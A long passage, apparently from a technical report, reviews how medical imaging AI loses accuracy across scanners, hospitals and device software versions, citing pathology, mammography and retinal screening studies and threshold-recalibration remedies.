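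*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) examined the effect of the scanner on models that find dividing cells, using 200 breast tumours and four scanners. The models were scored with F1, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct. The average score was 0.683 when models were trained and tested on the same scanner, and 0.325 when they were trained on one scanner and tested on another. The paper also estimated how much images differed between scanners, using a measure derived from the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. This measure did not reflect the losses in accuracy, so a site would be unwise to use it as a warning.

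A stricter design is to scan the same glass slides on every scanner, which keeps the tissue, stain and patients identical. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues did this in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), using 384 breast-tumour slides from one Stockholm hospital and five scanners from three makers, including two machines of the same model.

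Most of the 14 models that Thiringer and colleagues tested were pathology foundation models. These large networks learn from big collections of slides, usually without diagnoses, to turn each patch of tissue into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers then train a small classifier on the embeddings for each medical task. The team trained its classifiers on an American archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), to predict tumour grade and three markers that guide treatment.

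The AUC stayed broadly similar across scanners, but a model could classify the same patient differently depending on the scanner. Thiringer and colleagues measured agreement between the five scanners with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if every patient gets the same answer on every scanner and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the model and the task. The predicted probabilities also shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners.

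Changing the scanner, then, mostly moved the scores without reordering the patients, much like the scanner in the previous section that added 0.5 to every score. Recalibrating for each scanner should fix most of that, but not all of it, because in grading tumours most models also had a lower AUC on one of the portable scanners than on the others.

The two scanners of the same model gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the differences elsewhere come from the type of scanner rather than from scanning a slide twice. One foundation model, Virchow, still produced slightly different embeddings for the two. *UWarp* (2025) describes a similar comparison using a single breast-cancer model and 50 slides, each scanned on five scanners. Agreement again depended on the pair of scanners, and results from the 3DHISTECH scanner differed most from the rest.

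Thiringer and colleagues removed blurry patches from their training images, but they could not use the same filter on the five-scanner set. For some slides, the share of patches that failed the blur check varied substantially with the scanner, even though the tissue was the same. A maker who turns such a filter into a runtime interlock would need to test its threshold on every permitted scanner.

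The Stockholm study covers one hospital, one kind of cancer and research classifiers rather than commercial products. Its results show the effect that the scanner alone can have, but a new hospital would also have different staining and patients.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Many foundation models were trained on slides from a wide range of sources, so they might ignore irrelevant differences between hospitals. Several teams have tested this by checking whether a slide's origin can be predicted from its embeddings.

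de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier working from the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, named the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer type only 83% of the time.

A hospital's signature in an embedding does no harm if the classifier ignores it, so De Jong and colleagues examined the classifier's errors. Their main classifier gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, the training patches with the most similar embeddings. For each wrong answer, they checked which neighbours had caused it. If the hospital didn't matter, one in five of those neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, the closest ones came from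 the same hospital more than 95% of the time. The model was giving tissue from the same hospital similar embeddings even when the cancers were different.

A later and larger benchmark, PathoROB, covered about 100,000 patches, 28 tissue classes, 34 centres and 20 foundation models. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build it, the hospital a patch came from could be identified from the models' embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

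PathoROB gives each model a robustness index. For every patch, it counts the near neighbours with the same tissue class from another centre (SO) and those with a different class from the same centre (OS).

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

A score of 1 means that no near neighbour shares only the hospital. At 0.5, neighbours that share only the hospital are as common as those that share only the biology. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports scores ranging from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models.

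The same paper cites a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data, which suggests that larger training sets help. Thiringer and colleagues found no such simple pattern when only the scanner changed. They also found that newer versions of a model were often no more robust than older ones.

The studies also rank the models differently. Virchow2 was the most robust of de Jong and colleagues' ten models, but it was among the weakest in most of the Stockholm comparisons of embeddings. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (2026) simulated changes of stain and found two other foundation models more robust than Virchow2. These results aren't necessarily contradictory, because the first test changed the whole hospital, the second only the scanner and the third only the stain. A laboratory that plans to replace its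 scanner should give most weight to the scanner tests.

Some measures of robustness are also easy to misread. In Stockholm, an old network trained on everyday photographs gave very similar embeddings for the same slide on different scanners, but it also gave similar embeddings for nearly all slides and did poorly on the medical tasks.

### New scenery and bigger cars

Wildlife researchers use camera traps to photograph passing animals from fixed points such as trees. Each camera records the same background for months, so a model can learn to associate a species with a particular clearing. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery et al., 2018) used images from twenty camera traps to test how well models trained on a few locations work at new ones. The models generalised poorly, and classifiers, which name the species, did worse than detectors, which only have to find the animal.

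*WILDS* includes a larger version of this test, with 243 camera locations for training and 48 for testing. *WildIng* (2026) studies the same problem across continents, combining the Terra Incognita photographs from the south-western United States with others from the African savanna. Its images are cropped around each animal, which removes much of the background and makes scenery a less likely explanation for any remaining loss of accuracy. However, the species, light and cameras still differ between the continents.

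Driving offers a clearer example because researchers can directly measure one of the differences between sites, the size of the cars. A 3D detector draws a box around each car it finds, and it learns typical car sizes from its training data. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang et al., 2020) used sales figures to compare the average size of cars in the two countries.

| Average car | Height | Width | Length |
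|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.49 m | 1.79 m | 4.40 m |
| United States | 1.75 m | 1.93 m | 5.15 m |

These differences are large enough to make a correct detection count as a miss. If a detector trained in Germany finds an average American car and places an average German box entirely inside the car's true box, the overlap is about 67%, because the German box has a volume of 11.7 cubic metres and the true box 17.4. A common scoring rule, which the German KITTI driving benchmark uses, requires at least 70% for a car. The detector has found the car but made it 75 centimetres too short. That error is less serious than missing the car, but it could still affect software that plans overtaking.

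Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting a detector trained on KITTI using only the difference in average car size, calculated from the sales figures. Its results on other datasets improved notably, and using each dataset's own average worked slightly better. Average car size is a hidden condition, since no single laser scan contains it, but a maker can look it up before entering a new country.

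### What the remedies recover

Some remedies change the images. Augmentation randomly alters the colour or sharpness of training images so that the model learns not to depend on either. Stain normalisation converts every slide to a standard colour scheme. The PathoROB team combined stain normalisation with batch correction, which adjusts the embeddings to remove differences between centres. BIFOLD reports that such methods substantially reduced the risk of errors caused by differences between hospitals. But *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that even the combination left some loss of performance between centres.

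In another approach, a trained model adjusts itself to unlabelled images from the new site. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that this improved results on Camelyon17, where all the test images come from one unseen hospital. Self-learning failed on two other *WILDS* tasks, one with cell images and one with satellite images, where the test images come from many sources. The paper suggests this mixing is the reason, since the method works best when all the data shifts in the same direction. If so, a hospital network would do better to adapt a model separately at each hospital, and each adapted version would need its own site validation.

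Larger pretrained models help up to a point. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve pathology foundation models on eleven realistic kinds of image damage and on dissimilar data. The foundation models consistently beat an older type of network, but mid-sized ones matched or beat the largest. Variety in the training data may matter more than model size. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* also found signs that diverse data help more than additional data of the same kind.

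How the small classifier is trained also matters. In the stain-variation study, one system built on a less robust foundation model still ranked in the top three for both accuracy and robustness. A hospital therefore can't judge a finished product by the reputation of its foundation model.

**Several recent remedies train a model to give the same result when the same slide is scanned on different machines.** *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, and proposes a method that combines augmentation with a penalty for inconsistent answers. The method made the model more consistent across scanners without reducing its accuracy. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) used matched scans to train a classifier that predicts a lung-cancer mutation. The classifier became more consistent across scanners and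 kept or improved its accuracy, though the test covered only that task.

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a more general method called SPECTRA, which adjusts the foundation model itself. Its developers used a public set of slides with 46 kinds of human tissue, 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Given a patch from one combination of stain and scanner, the model had to pick the matching patch from 900 candidates. The candidates all came from a second combination, so the model could not use stain or scanner features to choose between them.

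The developers applied SPECTRA to seven foundation models and measured the PathoROB robustness index before and after. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Foundation model | Before | After | Share of the gap to 1 that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 69% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 72% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 62% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 62% |
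| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 53% |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 41% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 35% |

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the developers also used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. But the models also improved on a separate test with stains and scanners that were not used in SPECTRA training. Given a patch from one scanner, they found its match from another at least 99% of the time, compared with 75–98% before. They found matches across stains 88–93% of the time.

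Prediction accuracy changed much less. On PathoROB's own classification test, it rose or fell by at most half a percentage point. Across 38 other classification tasks, the average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038. A better robustness index therefore doesn't guarantee a similar improvement in diagnosis, which the developers did not test.

SPECTRA also worsened average calibration for four of the seven models. This matters because shifting probabilities were the main problem in the Stockholm study. Scores on one set of tasks drawn from TCGA fell by about five percentage points in nearly every comparison. In TCGA, each code for the source of a slide belongs to a single type of cancer, so a model that recognises the source can guess the diagnosis. SPECTRA may have removed this shortcut, in which case the old scores were inflated in the same way as the 0.931 for chest X-rays. It may instead have removed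 useful information about the tissue. The developers say their experiments can't show which happened.

A lighter method, described in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026), leaves the foundation model unchanged. It first learns from paired scans how embeddings shift between scanners. For a new slide, it estimates the shift from other regions of the same slide and corrects for it. This reduced the average distance between embeddings from different scanners by 16.3–38.5%, so more than 60% of the distance remained.

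Matched scans are easier to obtain in pathology than in most other fields. A laboratory can scan the same glass slide on any number of scanners, but a second mammogram exposes a woman to more radiation, so makers of X-ray systems will often have to rely on other remedies.

Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed using a general detector to find the animals in images from a new region, then training a species classifier on a fairly small set of labelled local images. This also handles species that the original model had never seen, which colour correction cannot do.

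When the cause of the drop is known, local information such as the car-sales figures can be much cheaper to obtain than labelled images. But correcting for the wrong cause can lower accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied their size correction between datasets from different parts of the United States, where cars differ less in size, the improvements were smaller and some results got worse.

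## Retrospective tests of imaging systems across hospitals and devices

Most of the models in those experiments were research models. Evidence about finished products comes largely from retrospective tests, which are external validations on stored images. Researchers run the unchanged system on the images and compare its output with each patient's known outcome, such as a cancer diagnosis within the following year, or with an expert's grade of the same image.

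Retrospective tests are cheap and put no patient at risk, and the outcomes are already on file. Researchers can also compare several systems on the same images. But they can't control how the images were collected. Patients, machines and record-keeping all differ at once between hospitals, and a hospital may have kept only some of its images, so the system isn't always the cause of a lower score.

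### How often accuracy falls

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021 that tested diagnostic algorithms on both the developers' own data and external data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. The scores of 42 algorithms (49%) fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the reviewers called a modest decrease. Of those 42, 21 (24% of all 86) fell by at least 0.10, a substantial decrease.

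A news report on the review by Ridley, in *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the full range of changes in AUC as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Change in AUC on external data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

The external datasets were smaller than the development datasets, so some of these changes are probably noise. But noise alone would raise about as many scores as it lowered, and 42 algorithms lost 0.05 or more while only four gained that much.

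*Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on lung scans, cites the review and mentions performance deficits "sometimes as high as 24%", but in the review 24% is the share of algorithms whose performance dropped substantially. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, so their review does little to help a hospital predict how a particular product will perform.

The review may overstate the effect of moving to a new site, because developers often pick the final version of a model by its score on their own data, which can inflate that score even if the sites are identical. The review may also understate the effect, since teams with poor external results have less reason to publish them, and some external datasets are unusually easy. Pearson, in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, quotes the reviewers' finding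 that one public set of breast ultrasound images contained "very straightforward examples".

A steady AUC also doesn't rule out a threshold problem, so some of the 40 algorithms with little change may still have needed recalibration. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that when models were moved between public collections of chest X-rays, their F1 scores, which depend on the threshold, fell much more sharply than their AUCs. The model that did best on one collection flagged almost nobody on another, with a sensitivity of 0.1% and a specificity of 99.9%. The size of the drop depended more on the pair of collections than on the type of model.

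Newer reviews are narrower. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six studies published between 2022 and 2025, most of which found small drops in performance on external data. For example, a system that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans had an AUC of 0.91 on internal data and 0.90 on external data, but its sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4% and its specificity rose from 87.2% to 91.2%.

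Reviews of single specialties found somewhat larger drops. Only 27 of the 78 studies covered in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) tested their system on data from an outside centre, and the median loss of accuracy was 6.4 percentage points. *Deep learning for detecting early gastric cancer with white-light endoscopy* reports a pooled AUC of 0.97 on internal data and 0.89 on external data, but the external figure comes from four studies and shows signs of publication bias.

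### One product on three mammography machines

The Swiss mammography study by Blum and colleagues shows a threshold problem in a working screening programme. The team ran ProFound AI, a commercial product from iCAD, on 22,673 stored examinations of women aged 50 to 69 who had attended six screening sites in the canton of St. Gallen in 2022 and 2023. Radiologists had found cancer in 115 of the women at screening. Another 15 had interval cancers, diagnosed within a year of a mammogram that the radiologists had judged unsuspicious.

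The study simulated a programme in which the system decides alone and recalls every woman whose score reaches the threshold. The common threshold of 23 maximised the Youden index for all three machines together. The team then found the best threshold for each machine separately.

| | Siemens Mammomat Inspiration | Philips MicroDose L50 | GE Senographe Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
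| Women with cancer | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| **Common threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| Women flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| **Machine's own threshold** | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| Women flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| **Radiologists without AI** | | | |
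| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Specificity | 97.6% | 96.9% | 97.6% |

The system gave much lower scores to images from Philips machines. Among women whose cancer the radiologists had found at screening, the median score was 75 on Siemens, 74 on GE and 28 on Philips machines. A radiologist used to Siemens scores might therefore find a Philips score of 28 reassuring.

A single summary figure such as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would have hidden most of this difference. At the common threshold, balanced accuracy was 80.5% on Philips machines and 84.0% on GE machines, but the system missed about a third of the cancers on the Philips machines and flagged more than a fifth of the healthy women on the GE machines.

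Separate thresholds mainly reduced false alarms. Across all three machines, the share of women flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7%, about 1,300 fewer women, and the system caught two more of the 130 cancers. On the Philips machines it caught four more but still missed eight of the 35 cancers. These results are probably a little optimistic, because the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, as there were too few cancers to divide the data.

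Each site used one machine at a time, so the three machines were used on different patients. Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history, previous surgery and whether it was the woman's first screening. After adjustment, the average score on Philips machines was still about 10 points below the average on each of the others.

Case mix alone is unlikely to explain why the system missed more cancers on Philips machines. Among the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the system flagged 60 of 62 on Siemens machines, 18 of 20 on GE machines and 21 of 33 on Philips machines at the common threshold. The 12 it missed on Philips machines were visible enough for radiologists to find on the same images. The tumours weren't unusually small either, averaging 21.1 millimetres on Philips machines and 18.9 on Siemens machines.

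This comparison can't show whether radiologists are better than the system overall. Most of the cancers are in the data because radiologists found them, which makes the radiologists' sensitivity look high. Blum and colleagues describe the system's shortfall on Philips machines as notable but not statistically significant. But the difference in the system's sensitivity between Siemens and Philips machines is hard to attribute to chance, because the margins of error at the common threshold do not overlap.

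Blum and colleagues suspect that the system was trained on too few Philips images. An iCAD executive told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. Image processing or how staff positioned the women could also have contributed.

The study excluded 4,256 examinations from a site whose machine was incompatible with the software until September 2023, and another 485 that the software could not process. The accuracy results therefore apply only to images the software can process, and a programme would need another way to read the rest.

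### Seven retinal systems in two cities

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Clinics screen for it by photographing the back of the eye. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven systems on 311,604 stored images of 23,724 US veterans, taken at Veterans Affairs (VA) clinics in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. All seven systems had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere, and the team gave them every image regardless of quality.

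The systems' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the grades VA staff had originally given. All the systems processed the same images, so differences between patients can't explain this spread. Differences in what counts as a case may explain part of it. The VA refers patients with any retinopathy, while many health systems refer only those with moderate or worse disease. Lee and colleagues told the companies which definition applied, but a system designed to detect moderate or worse disease could still have been at a disadvantage.

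Both cities used the same camera model, but the systems did better overall in Atlanta. Staff there dilated every patient's pupils, which Seattle's staff did not routinely do, and retook poor photographs. VA graders judged 2.5% of visits ungradable in Atlanta and 16.2% in Seattle. An operating envelope that listed only the permitted camera models would not have distinguished the two sites.

The share of flags that were correct was 25–39% in Atlanta and 42–63% in Seattle, depending on the system. Lee and colleagues suggest that retinopathy was about twice as common in Seattle, at 29.95% compared with 14.79% in Atlanta. However, their table shows that these percentages include visits with ungradable photographs, which the study counted as needing referral. Visits with a recorded grade of retinopathy made up 13.7% of the total in Seattle and 12.3% in Atlanta, so most of the apparent difference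 in disease is a difference in photograph quality.

The original grades may also be wrong, in which case a system's correct answer counts as an error. Lee and colleagues therefore had experts regrade 735 visits without seeing the earlier grades. Measured against the new grades, the VA's own graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. One system did about as well on both measures. Two others had a higher sensitivity (93%) but a lower specificity.

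The most worrying result was that one system missed about a quarter of the cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, even though the study counted only gradable photographs. The VA graders missed none of these cases in the same photographs, so poor images or unusual patients do little to excuse the system's errors.

Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies, but only five took part, and those that declined may have had weaker products. The five supplied the seven systems on condition that the study did not reveal which results belonged to which system, so a clinic can't look up how the system it plans to buy performed.

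### Retinal cameras

Some retinal systems have kept their accuracy on unfamiliar cameras. *Cross-Camera External Validation for Artificial Intelligence Software in Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tsai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) tested VeriSee DR, from the Taiwanese company Acer. Its developers had fine-tuned it on local images from a Canon camera, and the test used 1,407 photographs from two ranges of Topcon cameras and one of Kowa cameras.

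| Camera | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Canon CR-2 (earlier trial) | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| Topcon TRC-NW400 | 89.4% | 94.2% |
| Topcon TRC-NW8 series | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Kowa nonmyd 8 series | 95.7% | 89.3% |

The differences between cameras were not statistically significant, but the margin of error for sensitivity on the TRC-NW400 runs from 80.6% to 98.2%, so the data don't rule out a loss of 14 percentage points compared with the Canon. An ophthalmologist had also removed every photograph that was too poor to grade. The test therefore shows that the product can work on good images from these cameras, but not how often each camera produces such images in a busy clinic.

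Before fine-tuning, VeriSee DR was trained on a public collection of images from many kinds of cameras. Tsai and colleagues think this variety helped, which fits the evidence on diverse training data in pathology. Specificity fell to between 57% and 74% when the team counted even mild retinopathy as a case. The team suggests that small camera artefacts may look like the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark the mildest stage.

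*Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, also found steady accuracy across cameras. It used 19,408 images from Thailand's national screening programme and divided the cameras into eight groups. On gradable images, the AI system's sensitivity ranged from 89.7% to 98.7% across the groups, and its specificity from 93.3% to 98.2%. Local human graders' sensitivity on the same images ranged from 43.6% to 85.6%. The human graders' results alone might have suggested that some cameras were unfit for screening.

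The system was less consistent on the ungradable images, which made up about a fifth of the total. Its sensitivity on those ranged from 39.6% to 96.4%, and human graders did better in two of the eight camera groups. Patients also differed between cameras, and Srinivasan and colleagues say the ideal test would photograph the same patients with each camera.

A system can perform poorly even on images from a familiar type of camera, and similar products can perform very differently. In *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024) tested 21 algorithms on images of 156 Finnish patients from a single handheld camera. Sensitivity ranged from 13.3% to 96.7% and specificity from 20% to 100%. Each maker had chosen its own threshold, so some of this spread reflects different choices about how many false alarms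 to accept. The team had added 50 patients from a hospital eye clinic to include more severe disease, so the study's averages may not apply to ordinary screening.

### Separating the system from the test set

In a crossed design, researchers train one model at each of two sites and test both models at both sites. This can show whether an external dataset is harder or easier than the developers' own. AuntMinnie's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* describes such a test, in which the models classified chest X-rays from NIH and Rhode Island Hospital as normal or abnormal.

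| Training site | AUC on NIH images | AUC on Rhode Island images |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
| Rhode Island | 0.855 | 0.960 |

The NIH model scored higher on the Rhode Island images than on its home images, so an ordinary external validation would have shown no drop. But the Rhode Island images were easier for both models. The Rhode Island model scored 0.960 on them, so the NIH model was 0.036 below what was achievable there, although part of the local model's lead may come from local shortcuts.

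Differences between patient groups can also hide a loss of accuracy or create an apparent gain. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for an eye cancer, describes one model whose AUC rose from 0.864 internally to 0.931 on patients from the Mayo Clinic. The reviewers suggest that the share of growths that turned cancerous may have differed between the two groups.

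*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) proposes matching patients at the external hospital to similar patients in the development data, then measuring accuracy on the matched group. If the drop in accuracy at the external hospital disappears, its different mix of patients probably caused it. In one test, with four hospitals for development and a fifth for validation, a gap remained after matching. The paper suggests that patients with the same measurements may have had different chances of the outcome at the fifth hospital, a difference that matching on the inputs can't correct.

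Researchers can also hold the type of device constant. *External Benchmarking of Lung Ultrasound Models for Pneumothorax-Related Signs* (2026) tested a model for detecting signs of a collapsed lung on clips from outside sources. Some clips came from fan-shaped probes, which produce images of a different shape from those of linear probes. When the researchers used only the linear-probe clips, accuracy was still far below the level at the development site, so probe shape explained only part of the drop. *Beyond Benchmarks* proposes a more direct test for lung scans, which is to vary the scanner settings systematically and measure how the output changes.

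Comparisons between sites also need a separate check of how the images were labeled. Kubin and colleagues cite an evaluation of IDx-DR, a retinal imaging product, in which sensitivity was 91% under one grading scale and 68% under another, while specificity barely changed. A hospital comparing its own result with a published one could mistake the effect of a different grading scale for a drop in accuracy between sites.

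Published results for EyeArt, another retinal product, are hard to compare for the same reason. *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model for chronic eye disease* reports a sensitivity of about 95% in both England and the United States, but a specificity of 54.0% in England and 85.3% in the United States. The two studies defined a case differently, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures alone how much of the specificity gap comes from the product, the patients or the definition.

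Expert labels can be wrong. VeriSee DR appeared to miss four of the most serious cases in Tsai and colleagues' test. When the graders looked at those images again, they decided that two patients had other eye diseases instead of diabetic retinopathy.

Having people read the same images helps with several of these problems. If human accuracy falls along with the system's, the images may be poor, the disease hard to see or the labels unreliable. If only the system's accuracy falls, as on the Philips mammograms, the system is the more likely cause. The readers should see the same information as the system, and both should be scored against an independent outcome. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging* found that only a few studies had tested algorithms and clinicians on the same dataset.

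Retrospective tests cannot show how radiologists would respond to the system's flags. With separate thresholds for each machine, the Swiss system would have flagged 12.7% of women, about twice the 6.3% whose mammograms radiologists discussed at a consensus conference. Extra discussion might uncover more cancers, or tired radiologists might dismiss correct flags along with the false ones. To find out, researchers have to follow the system in live use, as UK breast-screening researchers have done.

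## Monitoring of imaging systems running at new sites

Within days of switching on a system, a hospital can count how many patients the system flags, but it takes much longer to learn which patients the system missed. Two UK screening programmes show that a site can learn a lot from these early counts but can also easily misread them.

### Google's system in the National Health Service

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system in the National Health Service (NHS) in two phases. The first phase used stored mammograms, mostly from 2015 and 2016, of 115,973 women from five screening services. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and the researchers compared the system with the first reader. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those found at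 the woman's next screening.

| | Google's system | First reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.1% | 43.7% |
| Specificity | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Women flagged | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Cancers flagged per 1,000 women | 9.33 | 7.54 |

Both sensitivities look low because more than half of the 2,001 cancers were found only after the screening. When the team counted only the cancers that the NHS had found at the screening, the system's sensitivity was 91.3%.

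The team chose a separate threshold for each service using older images from that service. According to a companion paper, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 local cases per centre for this and planned to do the same before any clinical use in the NHS programme. The system therefore entered its live phase with more local preparation than most hospitals could arrange.

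On the stored images, the system had already flagged 6.3% of women whose mammograms came from an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those whose mammograms came from its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. This difference was a warning, but it barely affected the overall result because only 4,692 mammograms came from the newer model, compared with 77,840 from the older one.

The live phase ran for about two months at each of two London services, between November 2023 and February 2024, and covered 9,266 mammograms from 12 sites. The readers never saw the system's scores. After about two weeks, the team compared the share of women the system flagged with the share the first reader flagged, then raised the system's threshold at both services.

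| | System, old threshold | First reader, same weeks | System, new threshold | First reader, same weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the system's flag rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's. After the reset, the system narrowly met that target at Service 1 but was still more than five points above the first reader at Service 2. Extra flags add work even if the readers can dismiss them, because each disagreement goes to a panel for arbitration. The team estimated from the stored mammograms that replacing the second reader with the system would increase arbitration reads by 60%, even at a flag rate of only 6.5%.

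The system seems to have kept its ability to rank mammograms after the move. Its AUC, calculated for each breast separately, was 0.98 both in the live phase and in a comparable analysis of the stored images. However, the scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

Kelly and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shift. The live images were taken seven or eight years after those used to set the threshold, and the services had introduced Selenia Dimensions machines by then. The human readers had also become more specific, especially at Service 2. That would widen the gap between reader and system, but it can't explain why the system flagged so many women. The study wasn't designed to measure how much each change contributed.

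The first reader's flag rate is also an unsteady benchmark for the system's. In the stored data, first readers flagged 11.8% of women attending their first screening but only 5.5% of women overall, because first-time attenders had no earlier images for comparison. The system flagged 7.1% and 6.5% of these groups. A few weeks with many first-time attenders would therefore raise the human rate much more than the system's, and could make a badly set threshold look acceptable. Kelly and colleagues found that both rates varied widely from week to week.

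Silent running protected the women from an untested system, but it limited what the team could learn about accuracy. Doctors diagnosed 73 cancers within the three months of follow-up, probably mostly in women whom the human readers had recalled for further tests. If the system flagged a cancer that both readers missed, nobody investigated the flag, and it was probably counted as a false alarm. The study also can't show whether readers would have trusted the flags, how an arbitration panel would have handled them, or whether the system works equally well for different groups of women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing the groups would take 150 to 200 cancers in each.

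The system enforced some of its limits. Software used recorded information to automatically exclude women with breast implants, mammograms with missing or extra views, and files with invalid headers. None of these checks blocked images from the newer Hologic machines, although the file header normally records the machine's model.

### A software upgrade in Scotland

In the Grampian region of Scotland, an AI system's flag rate jumped even though the hospital, the machines and the system itself stayed the same. Researchers there ran Mia, a commercial system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored mammograms from 55,916 women screened between April 2016 and March 2019. All five of the region's machines were Hologic Selenia Dimensions.

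At the maker's standard threshold, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women. Its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was too low. The maker had calibrated Mia on a range of machines, including the older Lorad Selenia, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. The researchers gave 16,204 local examinations to the maker, which used them to set a higher threshold for the region.

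With the new threshold in place, the researchers plotted the monthly flag rate and found that it jumped suddenly on four of the five mammography machines, on a different date for each. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| Monthly share of women flagged | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
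| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

Because the dates were staggered, this is good evidence that the upgrade caused the jump. A change in the local population would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time, and Mia itself had not changed. The human readers did about as well after the upgrade as before, so a service that monitored only their performance would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

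The maker then set separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it, on Mia's scale from 0 to 1. On examinations not used for calibration, Mia now flagged 13.0% of women and caught 91.4% of the cancers that the service had found at screening. The first reader caught 86.1% while flagging only 5.4% of women. Few women had received a cancer diagnosis since the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply another 35 cancer cases from one of the upgraded machines to set the second threshold. A service that upgraded all its machines during live use would have no cancer cases from the upgraded machines on the first day.

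The header records the software version, so a maker could block Mia's output whenever nobody has set a threshold for that version. The block would trigger fairly often, given how many software versions Mackenzie and colleagues found in use at the same time.

Google's system and Mia both flagged too many women on the Selenia Dimensions. This creates extra work, so somebody is likely to complain. Flagging too few, as happened on the Swiss programme's Philips machines, reduces work and is easier to overlook.

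### Live use with the machines frozen

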